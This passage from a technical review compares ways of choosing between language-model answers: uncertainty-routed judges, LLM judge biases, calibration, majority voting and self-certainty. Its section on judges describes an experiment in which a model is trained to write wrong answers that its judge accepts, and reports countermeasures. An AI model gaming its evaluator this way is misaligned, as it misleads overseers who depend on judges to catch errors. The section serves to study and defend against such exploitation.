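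Xu and colleagues combined a preference model with a judge that takes more compute to run. The preference model has 8 billion parameters, reads both answers together, and was trained on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before answering. The preference model's choice is used for most pairs, and the judge decides those where the preference model is uncertain.

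A reward model can be uncertain about a pair for two reasons. Annotators may disagree about two equally good poems, in which case the predicted preference should stay near 50% however much data the model sees. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and a judge can add little but its own preference. The training data may also have contained nothing similar to the pair, for example if the pair concerns tax law. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce and which a judge with broader knowledge may resolve. Xu and colleagues therefore use epistemic uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to the judge.

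To measure it, they replace the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. The layer turns the model's internal list of numbers h into a list of features φ, and computes a raw preference g and an uncertainty

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where λ is a scaling factor. The matrix Σ, computed after training, is small in directions that the training pairs covered well and large in the others. A familiar pair therefore has u near 1, and an unfamiliar one has a higher u. The system averages u over both orders of the answers. If the result is at or below a threshold, it uses the preference g/u. Otherwise it asks DeepSeek-R1, which can pick either answer or declare a tie.

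The table compares this rule on RM-Bench with sending the same number of pairs at random.

| Pairs sent to the judge | All pairs, by uncertainty | All pairs, at random | Hard split, by uncertainty | Hard split, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
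| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs to the judge gained 13.9 of the 20.1 points that judging every pair would have gained. By the formula q(b − a), the judge's accuracy was roughly 32 points higher than the preference model's on the pairs it received, and would have been about 11 points higher on the rest. The preference model was confident and wrong on many of those remaining pairs, and a threshold on u can't catch errors where u is low.

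Routing by uncertainty is especially likely to miss errors caused by style bias. The uncertainty measures distance from the training data, and a reward model that favors lists learned to do so from training pairs that contain them, so new pairs with lists get low uncertainty. Consistent with this explanation, routing at the same threshold achieved 94% of the judge's possible gain on the Easy split, 77% on Normal and 60% on Hard.

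Counting judge calls slightly overstates the advantage of routing by uncertainty, because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. Routing 44.1% of pairs by uncertainty took 3,007 seconds, compared with 2,615 for random routing and 5,642 for judging every pair. Interpolating to equal time reduces the advantage over random routing from 4.8 points to about 3.4. Xu and colleagues also used the combined system as the reward in reinforcement learning. Routing 18.3% of comparisons to the judge by uncertainty raised the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 28.1% to 29.8%, while random routing reached 28.5%.

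The gains on RM-Bench depend on the preference model being weak. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B already scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 on RM-Bench, including on the Hard split, so sending randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1 would lower accuracy on this benchmark. A newer judge might restore the advantage, but a developer has to measure the accuracy of both the judge and the reward model on the pairs that would be sent to the judge.

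### Is a small margin a good reason to ask?

A simpler rule would send the second judge the pairs with the smallest margins. Landesberg tested a version of this rule with an LLM judge, GPT-5, which scored four answers to each prompt. For a quarter of the prompts, the system could look up the dataset's quality labels and return the best answer. Choosing those prompts at random gave an average quality of 0.795, choosing the ones with the smallest margins gave 0.796, and the best possible choice would have given 0.834.

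The benefit of asking a second judge is the probability that the first judge is wrong multiplied by the quality lost when it is. In Landesberg's data, the first judge made slightly fewer errors when the margin was larger, but those errors tended to lose more quality, so the two effects roughly cancelled. If answers are either correct or wrong, every error on a pair with one of each loses the same amount of quality, so only the probability of error matters.

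A more basic reason for the failure is that GPT-5's scores were so coarse that at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. The margin was zero on all of those prompts, so it could not distinguish one from another. The result is a reason for caution with judges that give round numbers, but it is weaker evidence about scalar reward models, which rarely produce ties.

Asking the judge for its uncertainty directly worked better than using the margin. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge either score each answer five times or give a 95% interval around its score. The spread of the repeated scores and the width of the intervals each correlated at 0.26 with the benefit of looking up the labels, compared with 0.01 for the margin. Routing a quarter of prompts by interval width achieved 26% of the best possible improvement over random routing, compared with 5% for the margin. However,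 the intervals were too narrow, containing the labelled quality only 74% of the time. On maths problems, the correlation fell to 0.13.

Repeated scoring also raised the share of correct choices from 48.4% to 51.4%, but took 20 judge calls per prompt instead of 4. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, raised it to 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls.

The model of Wu and colleagues reads both answers and gets a finer margin from the probabilities it assigns to the verdicts A and B as its first token. One measure of its confidence is the difference between these two probabilities. A second measure is low when the model gives noticeable probability to tokens other than A and B. If both measures fall below their averages on correctly judged training pairs, the system appends "tie" to the prompt, which makes the model write out its reasoning. The table gives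 accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Benchmark | Immediate verdict | Always reason | Reason when unsure | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% |

Across the three benchmarks, the system kept 5,687 of 14,632 immediate verdicts, and 214 of those were wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of them. The system reasoned about the other 61% of pairs, a larger share than Xu and colleagues sent to their judge at any threshold except the one that sent every pair. On RM-Bench, the average time per pair fell from 25 to 16 seconds. An immediate verdict takes about 0.12 seconds.

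On JudgeBench's 700 comparisons, reasoning corrected 180 wrong immediate verdicts but also overturned 127 correct ones. A system that always followed the correct verdict when the two differed would reach 90.3% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the confidence rule.

### Checking two solutions together

A judge can also check whether each answer is correct instead of only picking the better one. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a maths problem with two solutions, write out a check of each, and label each one correct or incorrect. They generated the training examples with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and kept only those that labelled both solutions correctly.

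If the model labels exactly one solution correct, the system picks that one. If it labels both correct, the system picks one at random. If it labels both incorrect, the system rejects both. This last result is useful because a system could respond by drawing new answers or warning the user, and a margin can't provide that information.

Liu and colleagues choose among many solutions by running a knockout tournament in which each match pairs solutions with different final answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solves 42.0% of the problems in a single attempt.

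| Selector | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's 2024 Llama reward model | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Majority vote on the final answer | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| PairJudge tournament | 61.0% | 65.6% |

Part of the tournament's lead over the reward model may come from how often each answer appears rather than from better judging. A final answer that appears in many solutions enters the tournament many times, so it has more chances to survive. Plain majority vote, which only counts answers, also beat the reward model. Frequency can't help in best-of-two when the answers differ, because each is entered once.

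A separate test compared judging one solution with judging two, using the same training questions and compute. The paired judge labelled solutions more accurately, at 70.4% against 67.7% on MATH-500 and 64.2% against 56.9% on olympiad problems. Some of this improvement may come from the set-up, because the two solutions always had different final answers. At most one could be correct, and only the paired judge could see that the answers differed.

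Reading two answers together doesn't help by itself either. A preference model that reads both answers but writes no reasoning averaged 62.4% on MATH-500, across three answer-writing models and three candidate-set sizes. The best conventional reward model averaged 66.3% and PairJudge 73.0%. The preference model wasn't trained on the same maths data as PairJudge, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

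### Judges that accept convincing mistakes

A second judge has its own biases. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the small model Qwen3-4B compared pairs of answers, both with and without writing out its reasoning. It gave the same verdict with the answers in either order on 83.4% of pairs without reasoning and 91.3% with it. When another model lengthened the worse answer, consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Reasoning also made verdicts more stable when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers.

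Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10.5 points for 1.8 times the compute, while putting seven solved examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points for about 8 times the compute. On safety pairs, however, a written list of criteria helped more than reasoning. The list raised accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, and reasoning raised it only to 87.7%. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, remained below 50% on difficult chat and safety pairs.

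A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B to write answers to GSM8K problems that the same model, acting as judge, would accept. The answer format suppressed reasoning and kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Other judges that weren't used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers.

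The table converts Zhou's acceptance rates into recovery. If each rate is the same on every problem, recovery is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Implied recovery, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own answers | 65% → 91% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27% → 8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21% → 5% |
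| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38% → 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% → 55% | 31% → 9% |

Requiring all three judges to accept an answer helped little, because they tend to accept the same convincing mistakes. The answers came from a model trained against a judge, so they are harder cases than two fresh samples from an ordinary model. But the judges accepted many wrong answers even before that training.

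When told to recompute the answer before deciding, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. This fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the one shown. Hiding the shown answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well, because seeing that answer had been biasing the judge's calculation.

Suppose the judge reaches the correct answer with probability s and the particular wrong answer in the pair with probability w. It picks whichever answer matches its own, or picks at random if neither does. Pair accuracy is then s + ½(1 − s − w), so recovery is s − w, which is negative when the judge is more likely to reach that wrong answer than the correct one. With s = 0.93, recovery is at least 86%, since w can't exceed 0.07. With s = 0.3 and w = 0.5, recovery is −20%. In the February example, a judge that treats 1900 as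 a leap year will answer 29 and pick answer B.

The best-of-16 experiment in the same paper shows this limit without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge chose one of those it accepted. Zhou measured the gap between how often the judge accepted the chosen program and how often that program passed hidden tests. When the 1.7B model judged its own work, the gap grew from 20 percentage points with one program to 58.8 with 16. The share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%, so the gap grew because the judge accepted far more of the chosen programs.

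With 16 programs, an 8B judge had a gap of 0.378, where a larger gap means that the judge overstates quality more. Telling it to write its own solution first reduced the gap to 0.227, but the same instruction increased the 1.7B judge's gap to 0.637, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Every judge larger than 1.7B benefited, with little further improvement beyond 8B. A smaller gap doesn't by itself mean that a judge picks better programs, because rejecting more programs also narrows the gap.

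If the judge can solve the problem itself, the system may not need the two answers. In the maths experiment, the judge's own answers were right 93% of the time, and the answers it judged were right about 20% of the time. Even perfect selection between two answers could not have been right more than 36% of the time, so showing the user the judge's answer would have been far better. Having the judge solve the problem first is most useful when it is only moderately better than the writer, or when its solution is good enough to check answers against but not to show the user.

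### Correcting the judge's verdicts

If a judge's biases are stable, labelled pairs can be used to find and correct them. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a bias as a wrong level of confidence within a group of pairs. Suppose the judge gives the longer answer an average 80% chance of being preferred in some group, but people prefer it only 65% of the time. The correction lowers the judge's confidence in that group. It aims to match confidence to people's preferences across many groups and confidence levels at once, which is called multicalibration.

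A correction that depends on the group can change which answer is chosen, unlike Landesberg's rescaling, which kept the answers in the same order. For example, if a judge gives the longer answer a 55% chance of being better but overrates longer answers by 10 points, the corrected chance is 45% and the shorter answer is chosen. When the corrected probabilities are accurate, these reversals raise accuracy on average.

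The method finds groups from the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of how the two texts differ, so nobody has to name the biases in advance. With a 30-billion-parameter judge from Meta, it reduced the measured error for position by a median of 64% across the datasets, for length by 60%, and for favouring models from the judge's own family by 46%. Naming the groups reduced the length error by another 32% on average. Accuracy rose by an average of about 4.6 percentage points over five datasets, and on one of them, a large set of safety-related prompts, it rose from 63% to 69%.

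The largest gains came on the largest datasets, with tens of thousands of labelled pairs. With that much data, the correction may learn what people prefer as well as remove bias, which would make it partly a second reward model. Because the method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* learns from human preferences, it can't correct for annotators who favour long wrong answers unless the developer replaces their preferences with labels for correctness.

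A second model can also review the first judge's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a claim that most people chose a certain option. Another model then read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and made the final decision. The table gives accuracy for two of the four cues, with 200 questions each.

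| Reviewer | Majority cue: alone | Majority cue: as reviewer | User's opinion: alone | User's opinion: as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-72B) | 83.0% | – | 65.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 40.0% | 88.0% | 71.5% |

GPT-4o improved the results for the majority cue, where combining two weaker sets of answers produced a better one. Kimi-K2.5 resisted that cue best when it worked alone, but as a reviewer it cut accuracy to less than half of Qwen's. Like the judges in Zhou's experiment, it did much worse when it could see someone else's answer.

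Wang and colleagues therefore chose the reviewer separately for each type of cue, using a small set of labelled examples. On held-out questions, this method reached 88.4% over all four cues, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for no review. The method requires knowing which cue is present, but in a real system this is often unknown.

It also assumes that the developer has to keep the first judge. Kimi-K2.5 answering alone averaged 88.6% over the same four cues on the full set of questions, about the same as the selected reviewers, with one model call instead of two. A developer who can replace the first judge should test each candidate reviewer alone before building a chain.

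## What can agreement among further samples add?

Reward models and LLM judges look for evidence in the answers themselves. Another kind of evidence is how often the language model reaches the same result when it answers the prompt again. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, draws several answers, extracts the final result from each and returns the most frequent one. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, write the rule as

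ŷ = argmax_z Σ 1(yᵢ = z)

where yᵢ is the result of sample i, and 1(yᵢ = z) is 1 if that result is z and 0 otherwise.

This rule can't choose between two answers on their own. If they have the same result, either will do, and if they differ, each result has one vote. The system has to draw further samples and count their results as votes.

Suppose a question has two possible results, such as 28 and 29 days for February 1900, and the system draws five more samples whenever its two answers differ, then takes a majority vote among them. The correct answer wins if at least three of the five match it. If each sample is independently right with probability p, this happens with probability 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

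| Single answers right (p) | Pair accuracy of the vote | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% | 69% |
| 40% | 32% | 31% |
| 20% | 6% | 6% |

Voting amplifies whatever the model tends to do on a given question. At p = 0.6 it recovers 37% of the possible gain, and at p = 0.4 it does an equal amount of harm.

The 50% threshold applies only when there are two possible results. Suppose the model gives the correct result 40% of the time and each of six wrong results 10% of the time. With five voters and a coin toss for ties, the correct answer in a mixed pair wins 84% of the time, because the wrong answer it competes against is only a quarter as common. It would win 32% of the time if all the wrong samples gave the same result. Voting can therefore favor the correct answer even when most samples are wrong, if the wrong ones are spread across several results.

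Adding more samples to a majority vote doesn't always improve accuracy. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of calls, because the test mixed easy and hard questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a sample is right with probability 0.85 on half the questions and 0.45 on the rest. A single sample is right 65% of the time on average, a vote of five 69%, and a vote of 101 only 58%. Beyond five samples, accuracy on the easy questions has little room to rise, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling.

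### When the samples share a mistake

If a model has an 80% chance of being right on a particular question with two possible results, and its samples are independent, five matching samples put the odds at 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, that the result is correct. But a model that is right 80% of the time overall can be wrong in every sample on one question. If it treats every century year as a leap year, it will always answer that February 1900 had 29 days. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing.

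Such mistakes are common on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. Even where the answers agreed most, the most frequent one was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

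Stronger models also agree on wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where agreement among its samples exceeded 80%. That figure is rough because students collected Ding's data in separate runs and did not log the model version.

Althoubi turned written reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. But reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, which left fewer problems where agreement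 on a wrong answer could do harm.

Even when the voters are different models, their mistakes may be correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A wrong majority vote is also hard to correct by choosing again from the same samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three reasoning models answer 150 competition problems 16 times each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect selector could not have corrected the rest. Eight more answers from the same model rarely produced enough agreement to overturn the vote.

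Having the model write programs and run them worked better. Replacing the vote only when at least six of eight programs agreed on a different result corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 and overturned no correct ones. Running a program checks the arithmetic in a way that another written solution does not, although the program can still solve the wrong problem.

### Combining votes with reward scores

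Voting fails when the model that writes the answers is usually wrong, and a reward model fails when an answer's style distorts its score. Neither method is always better. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) reports that on MathVista, a set of maths questions with images, voting was more accurate than score-based selection for Qwen2.5-VL (79.6% against 75.4%) but less accurate for GPT-4o mini (68.3% against 72.5%). Since the two methods fail for different reasons, combining them may help.

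The simplest way to combine agreement with reward scores is to add up the scores of all samples that give the same result. Suppose two samples give 28 days for February 1900, with scores of 1.2 and 1.0, and three give 29, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The total is then 2.2 for 28 days and 1.2 for 29.

| Rule | Total for 28 | Total for 29 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count votes | 2 | 3 | 29 |
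| Add scores | 2.2 | 1.2 | 28 |
| Add scores, each raised by 5 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 29 |
| Add scores, each lowered by 10 | −17.8 | −28.8 | 28 |
| Add e^score | 6.04 | 4.49 | 28 |

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but it can change which result wins when we sum the scores of the samples that reach each result. A large positive constant turns the sum into a plain vote, while a large negative one makes the rarest result win. Summing e^score instead keeps the constant from affecting the winner, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor, but the outcome still depends on the scale of the scores.

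Another rule counts votes first and uses the reward model only to break ties. The constant does not affect the choice here, because tied results have the same number of samples. Suppose four voters judge a mixed pair with two possible results, and p = 0.6. They tie 35% of the time. If a reward model with a pair accuracy of 80% breaks the ties, and its errors are independent of the votes, overall pair accuracy is 75%, which is lower than the reward model's accuracy alone. At p = 0.8 the same rule reaches 94%, so the vote should come first only if it is more accurate than the reward model.

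A third method weighs both kinds of evidence. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weights from Bayes' rule. Each sample adds the following weight to its result, and the result with the largest total wins:

w = log [P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

Here s is the sample's reward score, q is the chance that a single sample is right on this prompt, and m is the number of possible results. The first term measures how much more typical the score is of correct answers than of wrong ones. The second term is the value of a vote. It is zero when q = 1/m, because the correct result is then no more common than any wrong one, and negative when q is below 1/m.

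The derivation treats all results as equally likely in advance and all wrong results as equally common. It also assumes that, once the correct result is fixed, the samples are independent and each score depends only on its own sample. Shared mistakes violate the independence assumption. If five samples make the same mistake in the same polished style, and the reward model is biased toward that style, the formula treats one misunderstanding as five independent votes and one bias as five independent favourable scores.

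Suppose the vote favours 29, but the reward model prefers 28 by a margin of 0.8. According to calibration on labelled pairs, this margin means a 69% chance of being correct, so the log-odds for 28 are log(0.69/0.31), or 0.8. The system doesn't score the voters, so each vote for 28 adds log(q/(1 − q)) and each vote for 29 subtracts it.

| Chance that a single sample is right (q) | Votes for 28 and 29 | Log-odds from the votes | Total | Chance that 28 is correct |
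|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 and 3 | −0.41 | +0.39 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1 and 4 | −1.22 | −0.42 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 2 and 3 | −1.39 | −0.59 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 2 and 3 | +0.41 | +1.21 | 77% |

At q = 0.6, the reward model's preference outweighs a narrow majority among the samples but not a majority of four to one. At q = 0.4, the answering model is usually wrong on this question, so the majority for 29 is evidence for 28.

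In practice nobody knows q for a new prompt. Kuang and colleagues estimated it from the reward scores, and for most reward models the estimate was off by more than 0.2 on average. An error that large is enough to confuse the first row of the table with the last, where the same votes are evidence in the opposite direction.

A simpler rule worked better for them. It gives each sample the weight log(s/(1 − s)) − log(b/(1 − b)), where s is the sample's score, between 0 and 1, and b is a threshold tuned on questions with known answers. Samples that score below b count against their result. If three samples reach the same result and score 0.3 each, while a single sample reaches a different result and scores 0.8, adding the scores favours the first result by 0.9 to 0.8. With b = 0.5, the weighted totals are −2.5 and +1.4, so the second result wins.

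The table shows average accuracy on MATH problems for five language models with 32 samples each. The selectors are process reward models, which score the steps of a solution.

| Process reward model | Highest score | Plain vote | Added scores | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-PRM800K | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
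| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-DeepSeek | 58.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% | 61.5% |

The tuned weights did best with all four reward models, but improved little on voting when the reward model was weak. With 16 samples on questions from many subjects, they reached 58.8%, compared with 54.6% for voting and 57.0% for choosing the highest-scoring answer. A developer could not apply this rule directly to Bradley-Terry scores, because they can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and have no common zero point across prompts.

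A trained ranker can learn the weights for itself. Ranking-Improved Self-Consistency, which Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, uses several hundred small decision trees to rank the results for each prompt. The trees receive five features:

- the length of the final answer
- its number of votes relative to the leading result
- its distance in meaning from the average answer
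- how well the least fitting step in its reasoning matches the rest
- how many intermediate steps its samples share

Training compares pairs of results for the same question and gives more weight to pairs whose order affects the whole ranking more. The features don't include a reward score. A developer could add one, but Marina and colleagues did not test that.

With five samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ranker was 6.1% more accurate than plain voting on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects, and 4.8% more accurate on MATH-500. These are relative gains, so a 6.1% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 53%. On PopQA, the ranker with 18 samples beat plain voting with 99. But rankers trained on general questions did much worse on maths, so a developer needs labelled examples from the intended task.

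When there are only two answers and they differ, agreement can't help the ranker choose between them. Each has one vote, and both are equally far from their average. The ranker can only compare their length, which is a style cue, and the fit of their steps.

### Answers that cannot be matched

Voting works only when software can tell whether two answers match. Two correct essays or computer programs are almost never identical, so each answer gets one vote no matter how many samples the system draws.

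Self-certainty needs no matching. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, compute it from the probabilities that the language model gave to every possible next token while writing the answer:

self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ the probability of token j at position i. The measure is zero if the model considers all tokens equally likely and grows as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.02, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51.

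Self-certainty can choose between two answers without any voters, and where results can be matched, it can also weight a vote. Kang and colleagues rank the N samples by self-certainty and give the sample at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^k. With k = 0 all votes are equal, and with a very large k the top sample's vote outweighs all the others combined. The rule uses only the ranks, not the scale or zero point of the scores, so it would also work with a Bradley-Terry reward model. The table uses k = 0.3.

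| Test | Samples | First usable answer | Self-certainty alone | Plain vote | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 82.1% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| MATH | 8 | 49.1% | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 17.7% | 20.9% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| MATH, level 3 | 4 | 81.2% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 84.8% |

The first three rows are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the last is a single trial with a small reasoning model. Self-certainty improved on the first answer but did worse than a plain vote in every row. It is therefore mainly useful where voting is impossible. For both models tested on programming tasks, it chose better programs than greedy decoding produced. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token.

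The benefit of weighting votes by confidence is less certain. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by a statistically significant amount. Weighted and plain voting gave the same result 98.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues trained models to estimate their own confidence more accurately and reported that, with 16 samples, weighted voting scored between 0.4 points lower and 2.6 points higher than plain voting.

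The Radial Consensus Score replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, use a small text encoder to turn each final answer into a vector u of length 1, in which similar answers should point in similar directions. The score is the distance from the weighted average of the vectors:

c = Σ wᵢuᵢ, scoreᵢ = ‖uᵢ − c‖

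where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The answer with the lowest score wins. Suppose three differently worded answers point at 0°, 10° and 90°. With equal weights, their distances from the average are 0.52, 0.39 and 0.90, so the answer at 10° wins. An exact vote would be a three-way tie.

The average of two equally weighted answers lies halfway between them, so they tie. Weighting each answer by the probability the model gave it breaks the tie, but only by choosing the more probable answer. This method therefore needs further samples as much as voting does.

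Nguyen and colleagues tested between 5 and 40 samples. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks with 10 samples.

| Model | One greedy answer | Plain vote | Radial score, equal weights | Radial score, probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.8% | 51.6% | 57.0% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.3% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
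| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8% | 52.0% | 59.1% | 58.6% |

The radial score beat plain voting throughout, but for the two larger models a single greedy answer beat both. The samples were poor because Nguyen and colleagues drew them with high randomness and kept empty or broken outputs. Part of the radial score's advantage over voting came from differences in how answers were written. In one physics example, six of ten samples gave the correct formula in six different forms, and the vote counted them as six separate answers. Matching equivalent formulas better would improve voting too.

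Nguyen and colleagues prove that equal weights favour the correct group of answers when it holds more than half the samples, but the guarantee is weak for small n. If six of ten answers are correct and the two groups point at right angles, the guaranteed success rate is only 9.5%, even under the best conditions. If the wrong answers form the larger group, the average moves towards them, as a vote would.

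### What voters cost compared with a judge

Each voter takes as much compute as another full answer, but the system can limit how many it draws. It can skip voting when the first two answers agree, and otherwise stop once one result has three of the five votes. In the example with p = 0.6, a mixed pair then needs 4.1 voters on average. Since 48% of pairs are mixed, this comes to about two extra answers per prompt.

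If an LLM judge is the same size as the answering model and writes as much as one answer, comparing a mixed pair in both orders takes about as much compute as generating two answers, plus the compute for reading the pair. This is less than five voters use. If the judge picks correctly in 80% of mixed pairs, it is also more accurate than five voters unless single answers are right at least about 67% of the time. A judge that is much larger or reasons at length can use more compute than the voters. Voters save time because they can run alongside the first two answers, whereas a judge has to wait for both.

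Other signals take much less compute. Self-certainty uses probabilities that the model has already computed. Huang and colleagues estimate that asking a model whether its own answer is correct, and reading the probability of "Yes", takes about as much compute as generating ten tokens. A scalar reward model has to process both answers but generates no text.

If the developer can afford answers from a stronger model, keeping the weaker model's votes may add nothing. Ma and Zhang started from 16 answers by the weakest of their three models and let eight answers from a stronger one overturn the vote. At every level of agreement they tried, this method was less accurate than a vote among the eight alone.
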